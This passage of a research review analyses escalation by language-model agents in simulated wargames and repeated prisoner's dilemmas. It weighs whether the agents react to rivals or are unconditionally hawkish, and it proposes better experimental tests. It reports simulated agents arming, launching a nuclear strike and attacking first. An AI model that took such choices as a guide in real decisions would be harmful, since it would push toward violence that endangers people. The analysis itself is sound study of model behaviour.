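GPT-4's average escalation score rose by about two points after either an invasion or a cyberattack, which is within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 escalated slightly more after an invasion and less after a cyberattack. Taken alone, the averages suggest that each model escalates to its own level regardless of what has happened.

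First-turn scores, however, did differ between openings. No agent has yet seen another's move at that point, so any difference must come from the incident or from chance. After an invasion, the four feedback-trained models scored between 4 and 5.5 points higher on the first turn than in the neutral opening. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap for GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4 also started much higher after the cyberattack. These models did respond to the incidents they read about. GPT-4-Base, which had no feedback training, did not escalate more after either incident.

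The gap then narrowed as scores in the neutral games caught up. By turn 8, GPT-4's score was 11.35 in the invasion games and 10.80 in the neutral ones, and GPT-3.5's was 22.57 against 22.18. In a runaway spiral, the effect of an early shock should grow as each side responds to the other, so this convergence is some evidence against a spiral, at least in hostile acts. It is equally compatible with weaker reactions that die out and with agents that escalate over time on their own, so that the opening soon stops mattering.

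The first-turn jump also may not be a reaction to threat because the scores average over all eight states, including Orange, the invader. If Orange's agent read that it had just invaded Purple and pressed the attack, the average would rise even if no other state responded. Scoring Orange separately would show how much of the jump was defensive.

The first turn also gives a rough measure of how much escalation needed no exchange, because no agent had yet seen another act. In the neutral opening, the first-turn scores of the four feedback-trained models were between 45 and 50 per cent of their averages for the whole game, though some of this early escalation may have been a response to what the instructions said about the neighbours. Escalation was higher later, when agents could react to each other. Reaction may not explain all of the increase, however, because each agent then also had a record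 of its own past conduct to continue and a summary of the day's events to read.

### Games without messages, history or past actions

Rivera and colleagues changed one part of the instructions at a time to test how much their results depended on it. They ran these variants only from the neutral opening, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, and again played ten games of each. Three of the variants help show whether agents were reacting to one another, because they took away something that agents knew about each other. One prevented agents from sending messages, another left out the states' past relations but kept their goals, and the third hid the list of past actions. None of these changes significantly changed any model's average escalation score, and the trends in military capacity were mostly similar too.

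Removing messages between agents did not significantly change escalation, which is weak evidence for unconditional hawkishness. If the exchange between agents drives escalation, cutting part of it should reduce escalation. The evidence is weak partly because ten games is a small sample. GPT-4's average in the neutral scenario has a 95 per cent margin of about 2.2 points either way. If a variant's average is equally uncertain, the difference between the two has a margin of about 3.1 points, so removing messages could have cut GPT-4's escalation by a quarter without producing a significant result. For Claude 2.0, whose average was only 4.79, the margin on the difference is nearly half that average.

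The variants also left most of the feedback loop in place. Agents without messages could still read what every state had done, and agents without the backstory still had the full record of the game. Agents without the list of past actions still read the daily summary of what those actions had caused, and the description of this variant doesn't suggest that they lost the daily changes in each state's military capacity. An agent that sees a neighbour's capacity rise from 7 to 8 can tell without the list that the neighbour has armed. A real test would have to remove all of this information at once or hold the neighbours' behaviour constant.

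In the example game, the summary would have given agents that relied on it a distorted account of the build-up. The first day's summary omitted that Red and Green had armed. The second day's included the claim that Purple "continues to prioritize its military capacity", although Purple had not used the arming action on the first day. All eight agents read the summary, so it could also have prompted several states to arm at once. In the published version, Rivera and colleagues nevertheless argue that the summary had little room to bias the course of the game.

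### The reasons agents gave

In some of their private reasoning, the agents describe a rival's build-up as a threat. In one game, GPT-3.5 was playing Red when Purple acquired nuclear weapons. The agent wrote that this "poses a significant threat to Red's security and regional influence". It then increased Red's military capacity and launched a full nuclear attack on Purple. This looks like a security dilemma, in which Purple was attacked for acquiring weapons that may have been meant to make it safer. But in the same passage the agent also gave the aim of establishing Red's dominance in the region, so either fear or ambition could explain the strike.

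Other examples don't fit the pattern. Claude 2.0, playing Purple after the cyberattack, wrote that it aimed to reduce tensions and would continue careful diplomacy with Green. It then wrote that it would increase its military capacity to enhance Purple's capabilities, without citing a threat.

Rivera and colleagues warn that a stated reason "is likely not an accurate predictor of why a choice was taken". They also chose these passages as illustrations, so the passages don't show how often agents gave such reasons.

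The researchers' tentative explanations for the escalation focus more on the model than on how the agents interact. They speculate that the agents tend to equate military spending and deterrence with power and security, which would lead an agent to arm even beside a peaceful neighbour. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that the models may have learned a bias towards escalation from writing on international relations, which in their view pays more attention to how states escalate than to how they de-escalate. Either tendency would produce what they call arms-race dynamics even if the agents were not reacting to each other's build-ups.

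### Looking for reactions in the game records

Rivera and colleagues released the data from their games, including the full text that agents received, with each state's actions turn by turn. A researcher could use these records to estimate reactivity directly, with a regression that predicts each state's arming from what happened on the turn before:

arming this turn = *c* + *r* × (rivals' arming last turn) + *q* × (own arming last turn) − *k* × (own military capacity) + error

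Here *c* is the constant push, which can differ from state to state, and *r* is reactivity. The term with *q* represents habit, where a state arms because it armed before, and the term with *k* is the brake. If the build-up was a race, *r* should be clearly above zero. If *r* is close to zero and *c* or *q* is large, the states were arming at the same time without reacting to each other. A second version could replace the rivals' latest arming with their military capacity, in case agents respond to how strong a neighbour is rather than to whether it has just become stronger.

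This is easier than with real states because the moves are simultaneous, so any reaction has to show up on a later turn. Each combination of model and opening provides 1,040 observations, from eight states over the thirteen turns that have a previous turn, in ten games. Only the games are independent of each other, so the margin of error would be wider than 1,040 observations suggests.

Choosing which states to count as rivals is harder. If the regression counts the arming of all seven other states equally, every state faces nearly the same total on a given turn, and a reaction to rivals looks just like a shared response to the daily summary. Giving more weight to nearby or hostile states would be better. The agents' instructions include the distance between every pair of states. Orange is at distance 2 from Purple and 10 from Green, so if agents respond to threats, Purple should be more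 likely than Green to arm after Orange does.

In one episode of the example game that fits this pattern, Orange held military exercises directed at Purple on the first day, and Purple used the arming action for the first time on the second. Orange also armed on the second day, but the third day did not fit the pattern, because distant Green armed while Purple built up its cyber capacity and formed two alliances. Purple may have formed those alliances in response to Orange, and a regression that counted only arms would miss such a response. Two episodes are too few to show whether the pattern holds, so the other games are needed.

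To avoid mistaking parallel growth for reaction, a researcher could replace each state's rivals with their counterparts from another game, played by the same model from the same opening. The state cannot have reacted to these substitutes because it had no contact with them. If their arming predicts the state's arming just as well as that of its real rivals does, the original *r* reflects a timetable that all the games share.

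Even a careful regression might fail for lack of variation. If a state arms on every turn, as Blue and Green do in the example, there is no way to tell from its record what would have made it stop. A regression also can't separate a constant tendency to arm from arming in anticipation of a neighbour's build-up. These limits arise because the records come from games in which nobody controlled the opponents' moves.

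### Later versions of the game

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral opening with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. They kept the eight states, fourteen days and 27 actions, so the agents could again choose to arm. They expected the model to escalate readily because it had less safety training, and tested whether simple changes by the user would restrain it. They played ten games under each condition.

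One change gave agents fewer than fifty words of advice, condensed from a review of research on escalation. The advice was that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening and may misread actions, and that new capabilities should come with clear messages. This is close to a description of the security dilemma, with reassurance as the remedy. It lowered the average escalation score by only 8 per cent. Another change was an instruction to use private reasoning to think about de-escalation strategies. It lowered the score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and reduced posturing, the category that includes arming, by more than 40 per cent.

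Explaining the security dilemma to the agents thus reduced escalation much less than telling them to look for ways out of it. If the agents had escalated mainly because they did not understand how arms frighten others, the explanation should have helped more, though a small model may have made poor use of it. The larger effect of telling them to look for ways out shows that a sentence or two of instruction can change how far a model escalates.

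The experiment doesn't show whether the feedback loop between states matters, because every state received the new instruction. The instruction may have made each agent less inclined to escalate or less reactive, but each agent also faced seven other states that were escalating less. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give the instruction to only one state. If that state's escalation fell as much as it did in the original experiment, the other states' restraint would have contributed little to the original drop.

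The other result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Elbaum and Panter found that lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average score by 48 per cent. In a spiral, fewer random provocations would mean fewer chains of retaliation. But a model whose actions did not depend on its neighbours' would also score lower if it picked rare, violent actions less often. Elbaum and Panter report scores and categories of action, but no separate figures for military capacity.

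Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the same code to study how newer models choose targets in an air war between six states. He ran 90 games with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, estimated from past conflicts, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This increase has the same two explanations as before, because one model again ran every state in a game. Drinkall left posturing out of his measurements, so the results do not show whether the states built up their forces.

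*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of written dilemmas for testing models, includes one in which a defence minister must either accept a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so a model may accelerate for reasons other than fear of the rival. The model also chooses only once, so it never has to deal with the rival's response. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has repeated turns and real opponents, but its agents can only attack or do nothing, so they cannot arm without going to war.

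## How models answer cooperation and betrayal in repeated games

Researchers have controlled what a model's opponent does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a much simpler game than the eight-nation wargame. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, see each other's choice, and then choose again. In most studies of language models, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

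Defecting earns more in any single round, but repetition gives a player a reason to cooperate, because the other player may respond to a defection by defecting later. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so self-interested players defect. Cooperating in the ninth round then gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the players don't know when the game will end, this reasoning fails, and cooperating can earn more than defecting.

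### Response rules and one mistake

A response rule determines a player's next move from the moves so far. A player that follows "always defect" is unconditionally hawkish, defecting in every round whatever the opponent does. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Generous tit for tat does the same but sometimes cooperates after a defection, for example one time in ten. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. The last three rules react to the opponent's moves and never defect first.

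If two players both follow tit for tat, one mistaken defection can still lead to a long conflict. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Player and rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, tit for tat | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Blue, tit for tat | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Red, generous tit for tat | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | C |
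| Blue, generous tit for tat | C | C | C | D | C | C (forgives) | C |

In the first pair, Blue retaliates for Red's mistake, Red retaliates in turn, and the two alternate defecting until another mistake occurs. That mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start unbroken mutual defection, which only a further mistake can end. Over a very long game, each player therefore cooperates only half the time. This holds however rare mistakes are, because when they disrupt cooperation less often, they also take longer to restore it. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, credit Molander (1985) with showing that tit for tat collapses under arbitrarily small error rates.

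The second pair stops alternating when one player forgives a defection. In each round after the mistake, the player who has just suffered a defection has a one-in-ten chance of forgiving it, so the pair returns to cooperation after ten rounds on average, while two grim-trigger players never do.

### Reading a rule from a model's moves

A round can end in four ways, and a researcher can count how often a model cooperates after each. The rules above would produce these percentages.

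| Rule | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the first two columns measures reactivity, because only the opponent's move differed between them. The third column shows whether the model stops retaliating once the opponent cooperates again. Tit for tat and grim trigger respond identically to a first defection, but only tit for tat later returns to cooperating.

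Scripted opponents make these counts possible. A model that plays a copy of itself may never meet a defection, and if it does, its own earlier moves may have provoked it. Even tit for tat copies the model's previous move, so a model that tends to repeat itself would seem to be reacting to its opponent. Opponents whose moves don't depend on the model's avoid this problem. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated at random, with a probability that the researchers raised step by step. All three models were more inclined to cooperate than people were in earlier experiments.

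Another method uses complete games rather than only the last round. It fits them to a list of candidate rules and estimates how many players follow each. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies this method to people and finds that they followed different conditional rules against an AI opponent than against a human one, even when they could communicate in the same way. If the same is true of language models, a measured rule may hold only for the kind of opponent that the prompt describes.

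### GPT-4 and a single defection

The best-known early result comes from GPT-4, which companies have long since replaced. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. After that first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It behaved the same way when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels or the unit of payment.

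When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds and earned more points that way. A failure to see that the opponent had become peaceful therefore does not explain GPT-4's apparent grudge. Greed could explain it, because defecting is the most profitable choice when the last round is known and the opponent never retaliates. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it responded to the same defection by resuming cooperation in the third round.

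*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found a similar difficulty in five-round games where GPT-4 played both sides. GPT-4 seldom went back to cooperating after a round of mutual defection, whether the prompt described the player as selfish or as fair.

### Three companies' models in evolutionary tournaments

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports nearly 32,000 decisions that models made in seven tournaments. Most of the tournaments started with a population of 24, made up of two OpenAI agents, two Google agents and two copies each of ten classic rules. Every agent played every other, and after each of the first four phases the rules and models with higher scores gained places from those with lower scores. After each round, a match had a fixed 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending. The prompt gave this probability, the payoffs and the moves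 so far in the match.

The last tournament included models from three companies, a random player, and a Bayesian program that estimates its opponent's rule from past moves. The first four number columns show how often each model cooperated, in per cent. The last column is calculated from those figures, assuming that two copies of the model are cooperating, one defects by mistake, and each then responds only to the previous round.

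| Model | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Average rounds until both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 49 |
| Generous tit for tat | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

All three models almost always kept cooperation going (first column), but they differed in what they did after a defection. Gemini forgave about as often as generous tit for tat does, but two copies of it would take nearly five times as long to return to cooperation. Recovery also depends on whether the player that defected last stops, and Gemini usually kept defecting after it had defected against a cooperative opponent, whereas generous tit for tat stops at once.

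Tests of a strategy against one set of opponents may not predict how two copies of it will behave together. Mahadew and Shock give an example with Bayesian programs rather than language models. Their program estimates whether a defection was intended or accidental. Against tit for tat, it coped with every error rate up to 25 per cent without a sudden collapse in cooperation. When it played a copy of itself, mutual cooperation fell to 25 per cent once the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, because each copy's retaliation confirmed the other's belief that it faced a hostile player. Tit for tat has no beliefs to shift, so tests against it could not have revealed this problem.

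The tournaments also show that one model can follow very different strategies. When each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated after 99 per cent of the rounds in which both players had cooperated and after 3 per cent of those in which only the opponent had defected. When the chance was 75 per cent, it did not cooperate after any of the four possible outcomes. It switched to unconditional defection because further rounds had become unlikely, which is the optimal response in game theory. GPT-4o mini instead cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves and disappeared from the population. Hawkishness in this game can therefore be a response to the rules rather than a fixed trait.

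GPT-4o mini's forgiveness also changed, from 15.5 per cent in the first tournament with the advanced models and a 10 per cent chance of ending to 47.3 per cent in the tournament with three companies' models, which had the same chance of ending. The opponents were different, and the model could see the earlier moves, so it probably treated a first defection after eight peaceful rounds differently from a ninth in a row. Both count as "only the opponent defected" if the model had just cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more in the last tournament because it recognised more capable opponents. The simpler explanation is that its opponents defected less often. They ran each tournament only once, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

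### Newer models against thirteen scripts

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including several from early 2026. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models faced up to thirteen scripted opponents over ten rounds. The prompts stated the number of rounds and replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with randomly assigned letters. These are the rates of cooperation after the opponent's previous move, pooled over the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

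| Model | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 react strongly to their opponent's moves, while GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of its opponent, so each of the two explanations of escalation fits some models. But defection is also the standard solution to a game with a known last round, so GPT-5 Nano's behaviour doesn't show that it would attack a peaceful neighbour in a game without that incentive. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which matches none of the standard rules.

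Affonso labels the Claude models "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", and compares the latter to grim trigger. The cooperation rates do not establish that difference. Tit for tat also never cooperates after a defection, so a rate near zero fits both rules, and GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator although it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Detecting a grudge would require looking at what a model does when the opponent defects and then returns to cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro also defected in every final round, which lowers its rate of cooperation after the opponent cooperates, even when nothing provoked it. Each of the larger, newer models played each opponent only once per game, so gaps of two or three points between them mean little.

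The changes between generations are much larger. Overall cooperation in these games fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The contrast Payne and Alloui-Cros drew between trusting OpenAI models and ruthless Google ones did not hold for these later small models.

### Taking retaliation for hostility

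A model's own defections can make a peaceful opponent look like an aggressor. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played 250 games of thirty rounds against five scripted opponents. The prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round and listed the last ten rounds. The researchers interrupted the model's written reasoning after each sentence with a multiple-choice question about what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do.

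Cooperation is the best policy against tit for tat, but the model's probability of defecting rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten. The probability it gave to the correct opponent fell from 56 to 43 per cent over the same period. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit for tat for a strategy of always defecting. In nearly 95 per cent of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. Reasoning also made its play worse, lowering its probability of cooperating from 71 per cent before it started to 35 per cent when it finished.

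This comes close to the spiral model. Mistaking tit for tat for always defect is understandable, though, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the two strategies have identical records. A player can only tell them apart by cooperating once and seeing how the other player responds, which means losing one point in that round.

Against a script that always cooperated, the model's probability of defecting rose from 60 to 98 per cent. This opponent posed no threat, so fear does not explain all of the model's defections.

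### From repeated games to armed rivalry

A model that rarely forgives, or that keeps defecting once it has started, will probably find it hard to end an exchange of hostile acts between states. However, the prisoner's dilemma has no stock of weapons. A defection ends with the round, but a neighbour's new missiles are still there on the next turn. Forgiving a build-up is therefore riskier than forgiving a defection, and a model that forgives defections may not forgive build-ups. Richardson's brake also needs a stock to act on. These experiments can therefore measure something like his reaction and his constant push, but they cannot show whether an arms race between the same models would settle down.

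Players also have only two moves, so they can't answer a provocation with a smaller one. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a test with graded moves, in which two agents each choose an amount and their profits depend on both. In the sixth round, the researchers raised the opponent's amount to 5.625, and the agent chose 5. When they cut the opponent's amount to 2.5 in the next round, the agent came back down to 3.75. The researchers describe the move to 5 as retaliation. But by their profit formula, the most profitable answer to 5.625 was about 4.7, so most of the apparent punishment may have been the agent seeking profit.

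Delays in replies also affect cooperation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), moderate delays of 5 or 10 seconds led to chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation, though agents often returned to cooperation soon after a single defection. With longer delays, retaliation came too late for such chains to form easily, and mutual cooperation recovered.

Prompts for repeated games usually state the exact payoffs, and each player sees what the other did. Agents in a wargame have to guess what they will lose by an action and whether a neighbour's new weapons are meant for defence. A rule describing how a model responds to the other player's moves in a repeated game leaves out these guesses, and Jervis attributes much of the security dilemma to them.

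### Disguised versions of the game

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most famous games in the social sciences, and models' training data almost certainly includes discussions of tit for tat. A model that reciprocates might be repeating a memorised strategy instead of responding to its opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random players and uncertain endings make memorised answers less useful. But tit for tat is easy to remember and works against many opponents, so a model could still do well under those conditions by recalling it.

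Researchers can test for recall by changing the game's appearance and keeping its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested four open models this way in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. When asked only for a move, the three larger models cooperated with copies of themselves in all fifty rounds of every repetition, even when the game's name was removed or the payoffs were rescaled. Much of this apparent peacefulness came from the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Replacing them with neutral labels ended the perfect cooperation, and in 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, no model settled into constant cooperation in any dilemma.

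Even with the familiar words, the larger models stopped cooperating when paired with the fourth model, Llama-3-8B, which defected in almost every round. The words seem to have determined how the larger models behaved toward a cooperative partner, but they did not make that cooperation unconditional. Not all models need the words to cooperate, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5 per cent of its moves with Affonso's arbitrary letters. Those letters replaced the words but left the familiar payoffs visible, so a model could still have recognised the game.

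A stricter test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) includes a version of the repeated dilemma in which cooperating always earns more, along with versions that have a new cover story and different numbers. It applies the same idea to the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. The responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below that. When given a fixed schedule of offers, only one of twelve open models, the only one with reasoning training, placed its cutoff correctly.

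Models do respond to payoffs in other settings. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that all the models it tested cooperated less on average when the dilemma's payoffs were harsh than when they were mild. But features that should not matter can also have large effects. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models often reversed their behaviour when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when he swapped the order of the two actions.

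## Attacking first out of fear, and what messages change

Fear can drive two sides to war before either has made a hostile move. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) considered two adversaries who might each strike because the other might strike first, and who each know that the other faces the same temptation. He asked whether these fears could have a "multiplier" effect that raises a small initial chance of attack, even between rational players who understand their predicament.

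Fear can build up like the multiplier in Keynesian economics, the field in which Schelling trained. In the multiplier, one person's spending becomes the income of another, who then spends part of it. Suppose 10 per cent of states would attack whatever they expected, and the rest differ in how much danger they will tolerate. Each extra percentage point of danger leads another half a per cent of states to decide to attack. The initial 10 per cent then brings in another 5, which brings in another 2.5, and the total approaches 20 per cent, so fear has doubled the danger before any state has acted. If every extra point of danger brought in a full point of new attackers, the total would keep rising until war was certain.

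Richardson's arms races settle or run away for the same reason, but their rounds are changes in arsenals, which an observer can measure, while the rounds in Schelling's problem are changes in what each side expects. A first-turn attack that comes from this reasoning looks like unconditional hawkishness. A scripted opponent that never attacks would not prevent it, because the agent has not yet seen how the opponent behaves. To test for this kind of fear, an experimenter has to change what the agent expects, for instance by telling it what the opponent will do.

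### How much fear is enough

Under the earlier payoff tables, holding back is Red's better choice in the stag hunt only if *q*, the chance that Blue attacks, is below one third.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, attacking is better than restraint by 1 + *q*. Fear raises *q* and so makes attacking more attractive, but attacking is still better when *q* is zero.

The stag hunt has two outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant, meaning that it is better for both sides than mutual attack. With these payoffs, mutual attack is risk-dominant, because attacking has the higher expected payoff (2.5 against 2) for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or show restraint. A security seeker that knows nothing about its neighbour therefore has a reason to attack it. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) credits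 the distinction between payoff dominance and risk dominance to Harsanyi and Selten.

More neighbours make this worse. If Red has two neighbours and an attack by either would do the same harm, the one-third limit applies to the chance that at least one of them attacks. If each attacks independently with probability *q*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)², which is below one third only if *q* is below about 18 per cent. An agent that would tolerate a 25 per cent risk from one neighbour should therefore attack if it has two such neighbours.

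### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford had two agents running on the same model play a game in which both choose at the same time, in each period, whether to attack or do nothing. If either attacks, the game ends after that period. Otherwise it ends after ten periods, but the agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a restrained opponent is best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

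Three variants each changed one thing about the original game. One added a third agent, another told the agents that there were exactly ten periods, and the last let them send public messages. Each of four models played all four versions twenty times, for 320 games in total. The table shows how many of each model's twenty games in each version ended in war. The counts follow from the percentages that Chupilkin gives with each model left out in turn.

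| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | Messages | War rate, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 96.3% |
| Gemini | 18 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 19 | 20 | 6 | 75.0% |
| Sonnet | 0 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 32.5% |
| War rate, all models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% | 72.2% |

Of the 52 wars in the basic two-agent game, 51 began in the first period, before the attackers had seen the other agent do anything. The possible causes of these wars are a fixed readiness to attack, the temptation of the best payoff, and fear of what the other agent was about to do. Retaliation is impossible in every version of the game, because an attack ends play before anyone can respond.

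Sonnet seems to have behaved differently from the other three models. With three agents, 59 of the 65 wars began in the first period, and the other three models fought 59 wars in total. With a known end, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period, which also matches the other three models' total. Chupilkin reports the timing only for all four models together, so these matches may be a coincidence, but they suggest that Sonnet's agents kept the peace at first and attacked later.

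### What a third agent adds

The war rate rose from 65 per cent with two agents to 81.3 per cent with three, which Chupilkin takes as support for the argument that more actors create more uncertainty and more reason for preemption. But a third agent would raise the war rate even if no agent became more aggressive, just as three dice are more likely than two to show a six. If agents attack independently, a 35 per cent chance of peace between two of them means that each holds back about 59 per cent of the time. Three such agents would all hold back in about 21 per cent of games, and the other 79 per cent would end in war, which is close to the observed 81.3 per cent.

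Individual agents were more likely to attack in the three-agent games than in the two-agent games. In the two-agent games, 25 wars had one attacker and 27 had two, so 79 of the 160 agents attacked, or 49 per cent. In the three-agent games, 149 of 240 did, or 62 per cent. The pooled calculation does not show this increase because it treats all four models as interchangeable, so it needs to be repeated for each model.

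| Model | Wars in 20 games, two agents | Implied chance that an agent attacks | Expected wars, three agents | Observed wars, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 78% | 19.8 | 20 |
| Gemini | 18 | 68% | 19.4 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 50% | 17.5 | 19 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0% | 0 | 6 |

The implied chances would produce about 78 attackers in the two-agent games, and there were actually 79, so it is reasonable to assume that agents running the same model decide independently whether to attack. On that assumption, adding a third agent should have raised the overall war rate only to about 71 per cent. The observed rate is about ten points higher, or about eight extra wars, six of them in Sonnet's games.

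Sonnet's change is unlikely to be due to chance. Six wars in twenty games with three agents imply that each agent had about an 11 per cent chance of attacking. At that rate, twenty games with two agents would all be peaceful less than 1 per cent of the time.

The other models were already fighting in most of their games, so their war rates had little room to rise, and the share of their agents that attacked is more informative. That share was at least 73 per cent (131 of 180) with three agents, up from 66 per cent with two. The minimum assumes that all three agents attacked in each of Sonnet's six wars. An increase this small could be due to chance, though the true increase may be larger.

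Fear would explain why agents attack more readily when they have more neighbours, since a frightened agent can tolerate less risk from each. It explains Sonnet's behaviour less well if its wars did come late, after several periods without an attack. One Sonnet agent called period 10 a "natural focal point" for everyone to defect at the end. That reasoning has more to do with guessing when the game would stop than with expecting someone else to strike first.

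Third parties can also discourage attacks, but this game leaves that out because a bystander never gets a turn after an attack. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) analyses an agent that has located one neighbour but cannot be sure it has noticed everyone else. Someone it has missed may punish a strike or help an agent that held back. In Dam's example, the neighbour is a known aggressor, so striking is better if nobody else intervenes. Over two further steps, striking is sure to remain better, whatever else the agent believes, only if the agent puts the chance of intervention at 44.5 per cent or less. Over two hundred steps, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

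### What the prompt leaves unsaid

Chupilkin calls his game a repeated security dilemma, but its payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so an attack in a single period is not evidence of fear. GPT-5 often described attacking as a precaution, and in one game called it "the maximin, risk-dominant choice", where maximin means the move with the least bad worst outcome. In another game, it wrote that attack "strictly dominates" doing nothing, which would be a reason to attack even without fear.

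Repetition could make fear the only reason to attack if payoffs add up from one period to the next, which the prompt does not specify. Suppose they do, with the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table, and that an attack forfeits all later payoffs. Let *V* be what an agent expects to earn in later periods if both sides hold back now. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 + *V*, while attacking a restrained opponent is worth 4. Once *V* is greater than 1, an agent gains by attacking only if it might be attacked itself. With one more peaceful period to come, *V* is 3 and restraint pays as long as *q*, the chance of being attacked, is below one half. With nine more, *V* is 27 and restraint pays unless *q* is above 93 per cent.

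The models seem to have filled this gap differently. Sonnet's agents described attack as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for a single best one, so they assumed payoffs add up. GPT-5's claim of strict dominance makes sense only if payoffs do not add up. Some of the large difference between the two models' war rates may therefore come from how they read an ambiguous rule rather than from how hawkish they are.

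The same ambiguity affects the games with a known end. Gemini's agents reasoned backward from period 10 and concluded that attacking was right from the start. That argument works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after a defection. Here, an attack ends the game and gives up all later payoffs. If payoffs add up across periods, both agents attack in period 10 and get 2 each. In period 9, an agent that expects the other to hold back gets 3 + 2 by waiting and 4 by attacking. Two rational players could therefore hold back until the last period. Most of the games ended in the first period, so the agents either assumed that payoffs did not add up or applied the prisoner's dilemma argument to a game it doesn't fit.

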